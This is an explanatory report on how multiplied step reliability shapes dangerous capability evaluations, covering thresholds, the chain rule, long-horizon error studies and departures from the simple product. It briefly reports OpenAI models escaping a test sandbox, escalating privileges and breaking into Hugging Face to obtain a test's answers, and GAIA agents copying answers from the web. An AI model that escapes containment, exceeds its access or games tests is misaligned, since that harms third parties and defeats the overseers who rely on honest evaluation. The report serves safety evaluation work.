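# Multiplied step reliability and threshold effects in dangerous capability evaluations

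## What is being tested, and why do the odds of each step multiply?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm, such as crippling a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon. Testers have the system repeatedly attempt tasks that stand in for the harmful one, then score the results. Hardly any of these harms come from a single act. An attack on a computer network, for example, takes many steps, and all of them must work. The chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step, so it can be tiny even when each step usually succeeds.

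*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in 2026 to get the answers to a hacking test they were taking. The models escaped the closed test environment, exploited vulnerabilities, gained wider permissions, moved from machine to machine and reached Hugging Face's production systems. A failure at any of these steps would have ended the attempt unless there was a way around it.

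### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

The companies that build the models do much of the testing themselves. The most relevant outside testers here are METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose work includes running models against simulated computer networks.

In 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether an AI system could carry out a harmful task end to end without people being the bottleneck. The test tasks range from questions that take a person a minute or two to projects that take more than a month of working time. Evaluators first adjust the model and its surrounding software on practice tasks, because a clumsy set-up can make a capable model look weak. They then run it on held-back tasks more than once, since METR found that success can vary a lot between identical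 runs. They also read the failed runs to check whether the model or a broken test was at fault. METR wanted a procedure that a small team could finish in about a month for a few million dollars.

The score helps the company decide whether it is acceptably safe to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which someone might steal), use the model internally, release it, or build a stronger successor.

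Most large developers have tied some of these decisions to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which included such thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 also call for them. Regulators have also used a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That figure is easy to check, but it doesn't show which steps of an attack the model can do.

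OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

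Preliminary evidence of a dangerous capability can change how a company develops its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company added monitoring wherever Astra used tools, and left many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, partly because of the evidence about Astra and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in shortly before.

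OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, as METR reproduces it, describes a model whose help enables a novice to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold concerns both the finished product and uplift, which is the gain in a person's or group's performance from using an AI system, compared with the same work without it. One route to the Critical threshold is a model that, with the right equipment, completes the full cycle of making such a threat without human intervention. But a test often covers one part of the work, or ends with the model stuck halfway.

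Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object to letting a test result trigger a set list of safeguards. They argue that nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. They also argue that a benchmark that tests one capability in isolation leaves out how capabilities combine to cause actual harm. Multiplying the odds of each step can help with this second problem.

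### From single steps to the whole task

Suppose a simulated break-in takes n = 32 steps. Step reliability, p, is the probability that a step succeeds, given that all earlier steps succeeded. End-to-end success, S, is the probability of completing all n steps. A milestone is an intermediate point that testers can score and start a run from. For instance, they might set up the network as it would stand after step 12 and let the model continue from there.

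Testers often have no agreed list of steps, so they measure a task's length in time instead. A model's time horizon, h, is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, 50% unless another figure is given. METR's 2024 protocol used a forerunner of this measure. It sorted tasks into levels, each four times as long as the one below, added up the model's success rates across the levels and converted the total into hours. A model that scored 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and 0% on all higher levels, received a score of 1.7 hours. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months.

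The product itself comes from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that steps 1 and 2 both succeed equals the probability that step 1 succeeds times the probability that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 did. Treat that pair as a single event, bring in step 3 the same way, and carry on to step n:

S = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Mathematicians call this the chain rule. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 runs of a three-step task. Of these, 900 get past the first step, 720 of those get past the second, and 360 of those get past the third. The step reliabilities are 90%, 80% and 50%, and their product is 36%, which is also the share of runs that finished. These must be equal because the product is 900/1,000 × 720/900 × 360/720, and the middle numbers cancel to leave 360/1,000.

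In this form, the multiplication rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so no experiment on AI agents could refute it. It requires that every step be necessary and that each p come from runs that completed the earlier steps. A tester who instead measures each step separately, from a fresh start, and multiplies the results is making the empirical assumption that an agent's chance of completing a step doesn't depend on whether it did the earlier steps itself.

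If every step has the same reliability p, the product simplifies to S = p^n. People usually mean this formula when they say that errors compound. It assumes more than the chain rule does, because a model that reaches the twentieth step must be as likely to pass it as it was to pass the first. For 32 steps, the formula gives these values:

| Step reliability | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Average number of steps completed before the first failure or the end |
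|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

The last column shows how much of the task the average run completes, which is closer to what an evaluator sees when runs fail. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, its average run completes more than a quarter of the steps. That looks like respectable progress, but the model finishes only about one run in 29.

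Real steps differ in difficulty, and averaging over them can mislead badly. Take 31 steps at 99% and one at 10%. The mean reliability is 96%, and putting that mean into p^n gives a 29% chance of finishing. The true product is 7%. The hard step is a bottleneck step, one whose low success rate largely determines end-to-end success. The error always runs in the same direction, too: unless all the steps are equal, the ordinary average of the step reliabilities gives too high an answer. (The geometric mean, the nth root of the product, gives the right one, but to work it out one must already know the product.)

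### Missiles, factories and break-ins

Engineers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten of Germany's V-1 flying bombs reportedly all failed despite careful work and good parts, either exploding on the launching pad or coming down early in the English Channel. Robert Lusser, who worked on the programme, derived what engineers now call Lusser's law. If a system works only when all its components work, and the components fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. His colleague Erich Pieruschka supplied the short form for equally reliable components, which is equivalent to p^n.

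American missile builders were soon doing the same calculation. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, worked out that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time. With 300 such components the figure is 5%. For a missile of 50 components to fail only one time in twenty, each component has to be 99.9% reliable. The least reliable component sets an upper limit on the missile's reliability, and every other imperfect component brings it below that limit. Weibull (1951) had applied the same reasoning to the strength of materials, where a chain of n links, each with a probability P of breaking under a given load, holds with probability (1 − P)^n.

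Economists know the idea from Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In Kremer's model, a product passes through n tasks, and its expected value is proportional to the workers' skills multiplied together, where skill is the share of the value that survives a worker's handling. Several weak workers cannot replace one good one, and small differences in skill produce large differences in output, which Kremer offers as part of the reason for the large income gap between rich and poor countries. Kremer, like Lusser, assumes that mistakes are independent. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, though, the model allows partial losses. A skill of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or it can mean a worker who always takes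 5% off its value. Only the first meaning applies to attacks, because an attack that is 95% complete may have achieved nothing.

In security, the same structure is called a kill chain. American military doctrine used the phrase for the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it to computer intrusions at the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Their chain has seven phases, starting with research on the target and ending with the intruder's goal, usually stealing data. An intruder must complete all seven, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The method also relies implicitly on the conditional probabilities of the chain rule, because an analyst who detects an intruder in one phase can assume that the earlier phases succeeded.

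Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the point with three attempts by one attacker over seven months. The first used an exploit that nobody had seen before, but it failed because the defenders had blocked the delivery. From cases like this they conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage. That seems too strong, because their argument depends on defenders learning from each failed attempt faster than the attacker does. Against a defender who learns nothing, an attacker with a 3.4% chance per attempt (the 90% row of the table, less rounded) has about an even chance of at least one success in twenty independent tries. The number of steps in an attack also depends on the attacker. Critics say the model fits insiders poorly, since an employee starts out past several of the links.

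The multiplication that hurt the missile builder helps the defender of a network. An evaluator testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities is in the defender's position, and can take some comfort from a model that does most steps well but rarely finishes the task. How much comfort depends on three questions. The first is whether multiplying the odds describes real AI agents, which, unlike a missile, can notice a mistake and go back. The second is whether it makes danger arrive suddenly, with a model improving steadily at every step but finishing almost nothing until late. The third is what evaluators should do when the runs they watch stop partway and the harm they are worried about comes at the end.

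## How much longer a task can a model finish when each step gets slightly more reliable?

Solving S = p^n for the number of steps answers this. Choose a success rate s, and let H be the number of steps at which the chance of finishing has fallen to s. Then p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

H counts steps, whereas the time horizon h counts human working time.

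| Step reliability | Errors per 10,000 steps | H at 50% success | H at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 100 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above it and allows a task about ten times as long, because ln(p) is very close to −(1 − p) when p is close to 1. At 50% success, H is therefore roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. H also depends heavily on the required success rate, s. A user who wants the job done 99 times in 100 is limited to a task 1/69 as long as at 50% success, while an attacker who needs only one success in ten can try a task 3.3 times as long.

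The score on a benchmark of short questions barely changes while H grows. On 1,000 one-step questions, a model at 99% makes about ten mistakes and a model at 99.9% makes about one. The score rises by less than a percentage point, while H rises from 69 to 693. Another tenfold cut in errors would add less than a tenth of a point to the score, and a few wrong entries in the answer key would hide it. The same gain in points also raises H more when the model is already more reliable. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to H, but going from 98% to 99% doubles it, from 34 to 69.

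*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula to argue that short benchmarks can make AI progress look slower than it is. Like p^n, the formula assumes that p is the same at every step, so the paper also reports experiments testing whether this holds for real models.

### Adding up numbers from a list

A model can fail a long task because it lacks some fact, chooses the wrong steps, or carries out the right steps badly. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the last of these, which they call execution, so they gave the models the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge was a dictionary in the prompt that gave each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan was the series of words to look up. At each turn the model had to look up the new word's number, add it to the running total and report the total. If the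 first two words are "river" (12) and "chair" (−30), the correct answers are 12 and then −18.

They tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If p were constant, an H of 15 would mean a step reliability of about 95.5%, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task needs no knowledge that a small model lacks.

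The main difficulty is keeping track of the total. Models did lookups alone and additions alone almost perfectly over long stretches. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

Why does accuracy fall from turn to turn? One candidate is the sheer length of the text in front of the model. Another is what that text contains, since by turn 100 it includes a long record of the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the record. They replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. (A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.)

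With a flawless record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the record. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. Making the models bigger fixed the harm from length but not the self-conditioning. Models above 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a flawless record, but their accuracy still fell as the record contained more errors.

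The multiplication rule uses the reliability of each step in runs that have had no errors so far, so the model has no earlier mistakes to imitate. Self-conditioning therefore can't lower the chance of a flawless run, but the loss of reliability as runs get longer can. Self-conditioning lowers reliability only after the first mistake, so it matters most on tasks where an agent could otherwise recover.

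*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested how a single planted mistake affects a model's later steps. Qwen3-8B worked through a ledger and numbered each record. Around record 100, Serval raised the number in the model's latest answer by ten. In 20 of 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in 20 of 20 runs.

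Realistic agents seem to have this problem too. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world). They warn that judging which steps in such runs are correct is subjective.

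The attempted fixes had mixed results. Telling models to recheck the total before each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the checking used up the available context sooner. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the recheck. Showing a model only its last few turns worked better, but only because a running sum doesn't depend on anything earlier than the last total.

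### What reasoning before answering changed

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. The set-up also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn started fairly fresh, which may also explain the result. Asking the ordinary Gemma3 models to think step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning.

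Reasoning also let models handle far longer lists at once. The team gave each model all the words together and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. The table shows the results for four leading models of the time, with the step reliability that the formula gives for each list length at s = 80%.

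| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied step reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

These models differ by at most a fifth of a percentage point per step, too little for an ordinary short test to detect, yet the lists they can add differ 18-fold in length. The lengths are rough because the team ran each frontier model on only 20 to 50 samples. A network could also, in theory, add a list in parallel, so the team repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix products, which are harder to parallelise. Even the largest models failed to multiply two matrices without reasoning, but they managed substantially more with it.

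The length of task that models can complete without written reasoning has also grown, but more slowly. It has doubled roughly every year, according to Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whereas METR's general figure doubles every few months.

### Chained maths problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) used harder steps than looking up a number and adding it. They chained grade-school word problems from a standard collection called GSM8K so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next, and scored only the final answer. For instance, a babysitter's earnings in the first problem set the price of a wallet in the second.

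The study's main model was Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small model with three billion parameters. It solved 82.8% of single problems. If solving two in a row were no harder than solving each separately, it would have solved 68.5% of pairs, but it solved 35.1%.

| Problems in the chain | Product of single-problem accuracies | Original model | After training on single problems | After training on chains |
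|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |

At five problems the product is more than ten times the original model's true accuracy. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long tasks need abilities that single problems never exercise, such as keeping intermediate values straight and reusing them in the right place. They write the chance of still being right after problem j as

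S_j = p × σ_j × S_(j−1)

where p is single-problem accuracy and σ_j is the extra reliability needed at position j in the chain. If every σ is 1, this reduces to p^n.

The paper's best evidence is in the last two columns of the table, which compare two models trained by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. One model trained only on single problems, the other on chains that grew from one problem to five. The first ended up slightly better at single problems but much worse at chains, which couldn't happen if single-problem accuracy alone determined accuracy on chains. The chain-trained model also did better on chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in its training, even when each model had 128 tries.

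The chain rule still holds in this experiment, but the shortcut of multiplying fresh-start results fails. Dividing each of the original model's accuracies by the one before gives a rough estimate of the true conditional probabilities: 42% for the second problem, then 57%, 33% and 53%. So there is a large loss as soon as a second problem is added, and it doesn't grow steadily after that. Some of the loss may come from the format, since a problem is harder to read when one of its numbers is replaced by a reference to an earlier answer.

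Stronger models also fall short of the product of their single-problem accuracies, but not on every test. *R-Horizon* (2025) reports a similar test of 25 reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from AIME25, the 2025 edition of a hard American school math competition, but only 24.6% of chains of five, where the product would be about 51%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 69.2% of five-problem chains from the 2024 competition, close to the product of 72%. On chains from the 2025 competition it solved 29.2%, against a product of 67%, although its accuracy on single problems was almost the same in both years. As the chains got longer, models often stopped early and answered only some of the problems.

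### Does step reliability hold steady?

Most of the controlled experiments from 2026 use older or smaller models than the current best, so they are better evidence of how errors accumulate than of how long a task today's systems can finish. Accuracy still falls as tasks get longer. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), average accuracy across models was about 43 percentage points lower on 95-step arithmetic procedures than on 5-step ones.

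*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) fitted p^n to 6,000 trials of 5 to 50 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's step reliability was 98.7% when it tracked the values of seven variables, 92.9% when it tracked objects on a small grid, and 86.3% when it tracked alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each change has knock-on effects. These reliabilities give H values of 53, 9.4 and 4.7 steps respectively. A model's p therefore depends on the task, so an evaluator can't measure it once and reuse it for other tasks.

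Chapra and colleagues report that the formula explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on the variables and grid tasks. Some of its predictions for the grid task are still far off. The fitted curve predicts a score of 48% for Claude at 10 steps and 2.5% at 50, but Claude scored 25% and 10%. Lucky answers may partly explain why Claude did better than predicted at 50 steps, since 14.5% of correct answers in the benchmark came after a wrong intermediate step.

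If p falls during the task, H shrinks quickly. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, puzzles that required reordering a row of items by swapping neighbours. For GPT-4o, they fitted an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. A statistical test rejected a constant rate. H would be 34 steps at a constant 2%, but with the rising rate it is 22, which is about where GPT-4o's measured accuracy fell to 50%. Across the models, accuracy fell to 50% between 19 and 31 steps.

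However, a puzzle that needs more swaps also takes more searching to solve, so worse planning could explain part of the growth in errors. *SokoBench* (Monti, 2026) found that planning in simplified box-pushing puzzles deteriorated once a solution took more than 25 moves. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim) found a similar limit in logical deduction when it tested eight reasoning models on problems up to 22 steps deep. Every model's accuracy fell to chance level as the depth grew.

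An error rate can also appear to rise with length because the later steps are harder. In Serval's ledger, Qwen3-8B had to flag repeated records. Its hazard rate (the rate of failing at a given point, given no failure so far) rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the next 200. But when the earlier copy was only 5 or 40 records back, the model missed no more repeats late in the run than early on. The increase came from copies 150 or 300 records back, which can only occur late, and from false alarms on new records. The model's count of the records had no errors in 8,000 steps, but it failed in all 20 runs when Serval put irrelevant text before each message. *LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that errors cluster on a few bottleneck steps.

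The software around a model can matter as much as the number of steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash (a fixed-length fingerprint of a text) through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call, and one slip would ruin the result. If the model handled each call correctly with probability p = 99%, it would succeed 14% of the time.

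Through one provider, 34 runs produced an answer and 21 were right, which implies a p of about 99.75%. Another 71 runs produced no answer, including some development runs that the team had aborted. Counting all 71 as failures lowers success to 20% and p to 99.2%. Nearly half of the 71 runs stopped within the first 24 calls, and seven longer runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, whereas a constant p would have spread the failures evenly.

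Success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. In the running-sum task, however, removing old reasoning did no apparent harm and may have helped. The effect presumably depends on whether the visible answers contain everything the next step needs.

### From running sums to open-ended tasks

Controlled tasks, unlike realistic ones, can show that a model with all the facts and the right plan still fails if the task is long enough. When an agent fails at a realistic task, it is often hard to tell whether it lacked knowledge, planned badly or made a mistake carrying out a good plan.

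The values of p and n from these experiments don't carry over to an attack on a network. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and o3 could make about 29 puzzle moves, but neither figure converts into a number of steps in a break-in. The number of steps in a task also depends on the tools available. An agent with a programming tool could add 2,176 numbers in a single step by writing one short program. When Guo and colleagues gave their models an exact puzzle solver, accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 moves rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. A limit measured without tools is therefore a poor guide to what the same model can do in a dangerous capability evaluation that provides them.

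Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long tasks in the real world. "Necessary" seems too strong, since a tool can do the adding. They are right that improvement is not sufficient, because in open-ended work several plans may succeed, the number and difficulty of the steps depend on the plan, and an agent can often undo a mistake.

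Length also affects some kinds of realistic work much more than others. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from five minutes or less to two hours or more. Each task had several subtasks, weighted by importance. In software engineering, the weighted share of subtasks that models completed fell from 90% on the shortest tasks to 44% on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 74% to 71%. These scores include partial completion, so the chance of finishing a whole document task could have fallen more.

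## When is the simple product wrong?

The formula p^n assumes that an agent has one try at each step, the same chance of success each time, and only one path to the goal. Real agents break all of these assumptions. Most of the departures make success more likely than p^n predicts, so a small product should not reassure an evaluator. But mistakes that spoil later work make success less likely.

### Retrying a failed step

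Suppose an agent gets a step right 90% of the time, can tell whether it worked, and has three tries. If the tries are independent, all three fail one time in 1,000, so the agent gets past the step 99.9% of the time. It then finishes a task of 32 such steps 97% of the time, compared with 3% if it had only one try per step. The chain rule still holds if p is the chance of getting past a step within three tries, rather than on a single try.

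The gain from retrying depends on noticing failures. If the agent notices only half of them, and an unnoticed failure ends the task, it gets past each step 94.7% of the time and finishes the 32-step task 18% of the time. The same figures apply to an intruder who notices every failure, but half of whose failures set off an alarm that ends the task. The gain also depends on attempts at the same step being independent. If each step has a 5% chance of being beyond the model however often it tries, retries can't raise the success rate on the 32-step task above about 19%.

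Agents seem to recover well from faults that come with an error message. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. In one test, they deliberately made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%. If that applied to every tool call, an agent that gave up at the first fault would finish a ten-call task only 11% of the time. But 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team posts its scores.

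A model usually gets no error message for its own mistakes. When Serval raised a model's count by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in every run. Retries should therefore help most when failure is obvious at once, as with a rejected password, and less in laboratory work, where a mistake may not show for days.

Khanal and colleagues recommend cutting long tasks into short segments and restarting the agent at each boundary. They calculate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on their longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. That can't be right if every segment has to succeed, because four segments at 92.9% give 74%, which is lower than the rate without restarts. The benefit would come from checking each segment and repeating the ones that fail. With one independent repeat allowed per segment, the success rate for the whole task would be 98%.

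### One cause behind many failures

Steps often succeed or fail together because something affects all of them. Suppose an agent's tools are set up correctly in 90% of runs, and the agent succeeds at every step in those runs and fails at every step in the rest. Each step, tested alone, succeeds 90% of the time, and so does the whole chain, whether it has two steps or 32. In the chain rule, p is 90% for the first step and 100% for every later one, since any run that gets past the first step must have working tools.

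For two steps A and B, the general formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when success at one step makes success at the other more likely. If both steps succeed 90% of the time, the simple product is 81%. The true chance that both succeed can be as low as 80%, if the two failures never happen in the same run, or as high as 90%, if they always do. For 32 such steps, the chance of finishing can be anything from 0% to 90%, and a tester who has only measured each step separately can't narrow that range without knowing how failures at different steps are correlated.

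A paediatrician made this mistake in a British murder case by squaring the chance of one cot death in a family, 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million for two. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* explains that cot deaths tend to run in families, possibly because of shared genes or surroundings, so the chance of two is higher than the product.

If each step's overall success rate stays the same, positively correlated errors make success fall more slowly than p^n, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs have none. Khanal and colleagues wrongly argue that such errors make success fall faster.

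Their data don't clearly show a faster fall either. They treat a long task as equivalent to four short ones and highlight Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8% of short tasks. The fourth power of that is 33%, but the model solved 22% of long tasks. By the same calculation, though, eight of their ten models did better than predicted on long tasks. Mistral Small, for example, solved 63% of them, compared with a predicted 30%. On medium tasks, which they treat as two short ones, six of the ten did worse than predicted.

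### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, each with 20 steps. The model gets each step right 99% of the time in the easy tasks and 50% of the time in the hard ones. It then finishes 82% of the easy tasks and about one in a million of the hard ones, or 41% overall. The simple product, calculated from the average step reliability of 74.5%, is 0.745^20, or 0.3%.

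Uneven steps within a single task have the opposite effect, because every run has to get past the hard ones. When difficulty varies between tasks, the easy tasks have no hard steps and keep the overall success rate up.

A mixture like this also makes the hazard rate appear to fall with length. In the example, the hazard is constant within every task, at either 1% or 50% per step. Over 1,000 runs, half on each kind of task, an evaluator would expect to measure this:

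| Step | Easy runs still going | Hard runs still going | Measured hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 25.5% |
| 2 | 495 | 250 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 490 | 125 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 480 | 31 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 457 | 1 | 1.1% |

The hard runs fail early, and by step 10 almost every run still going is an easy one, so the failure rate per step falls even though the agent hasn't become more reliable. A Weibull curve with κ below 1, fitted to results from many tasks, may therefore reflect only the mix of tasks. An evaluator worried about one particular attack can't estimate its chance of success from the combined curve without knowing which kind of task the attack resembles.

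Repeated runs of the same tasks can reveal such a mixture. Khanal and colleagues cite a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on a single run and 25% on all eight of eight runs. If it had a 61% chance of solving each task on every run, it would have solved only about 2% of them all eight times. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost always and others much less often.

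Rabanser and colleagues measure this directly. They run each task five times and compute

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded, then average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome, good or bad, and close to 0 if the runs split almost evenly. An agent with 60% accuracy could score 1 by always solving the same 60% of tasks, or about 0.23 on average by having a 60% chance at each. (The preprint's formula gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, and the team corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake.)

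They conclude that agents remain inconsistent even as their accuracy improves, and that larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones. This may be because larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable overall.

Still, an agent's success depends far more on the task than on luck. One agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 0.85. If it had an 80% chance at every task, its consistency over five runs would average about 0.49. A consistency of 0.85 implies that its average failure came on a task it solved in only about 19% of runs, so trying again would often not have helped. The team turned off random sampling in the models that allow it, so agents with normal settings may vary more.

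### Long tasks with few steps

Khanal and colleagues' software scores fell much more than their document scores as tasks got longer, partly because they sorted tasks by human working time, which is a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25. An agent that gets each call right 98% of the time would finish a six-call task 89% of the time and a 20-call task 67% of the time.

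The software average also mixes very different models. On tasks of half an hour or more, the average was 43%, but five of the ten models completed 70% to 82% of the software work outright and the other five completed 0.5% to 21%. The three strongest models overall completed 84% to 94% of document tasks of that length, so partial credit alone does not explain their flat document scores.

### Other routes and skipped steps

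An agent with two ways of doing a step fails at that step only if both fail. If a task has 20 steps that each succeed half the time, the chance of finishing is about one in a million. Adding a second, independent route to every step, also with a 50% chance, raises each step's success rate to 75% and the chance of finishing to 0.3%, more than 3,000 times higher. With three such routes per step, the chance of finishing is 7%. Skipping steps also helps. If the agent can do without five of the original 20, its chance is about one in 33,000.

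Agents rarely follow one fixed sequence. Rabanser and colleagues compared each agent's actions across repeated runs of the same task. On a scale where 1 means identical, the mix of actions scored 0.77 to 0.90, while their order scored only 0.58 to 0.78.

Sometimes an agent skips the task. When the Princeton team checked their GAIA results, they found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the answers. An evaluator who had multiplied the agent's chances of succeeding at searching, reading and calculating would have badly underestimated its chance of a correct answer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to take the same kind of shortcut.

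An estimate can also include too many routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a long list of alternatives can inflate an estimate just as a long list of requirements can shrink it. Ten routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works if the routes are independent. If all ten share a step, and that step is what usually fails, the true figure may be barely above 5%.

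### Mistakes that spoil later work

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of passing each of 32 steps as long as its earlier work is sound. The simple product is 72%. But suppose also that one in 20 of the steps it passes leaves an unnoticed flaw, such as a wrong entry in its notes, and that from then on it passes each step only 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing falls to 27%. A tester who measured every step from a clean start would still predict 72%. The chain rule gives the right answer because it uses the pass rate for each step among the runs that reached it, including those with flaws.

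A model's tendency to repeat its own errors is one example of this, but an error can do the same damage without causing more errors. A program built on a misread requirement may fail the final test even if every later line is correct.

Khanal and colleagues think early mistakes persist in realistic work. As evidence, they report that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of the shortest tasks without completing the first subtask, but 25% of the longest. That fits their explanation, but the first subtask of a long project may also be harder. They also gave the models a notepad whose contents the software showed again at every turn. It improved none of the ten models' scores on long tasks and lowered six, with Kimi K2.5's falling from 0.85 to 0.71. They blame the extra tool calls and the growing text.

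### Twenty hurdles to a nuclear bomb

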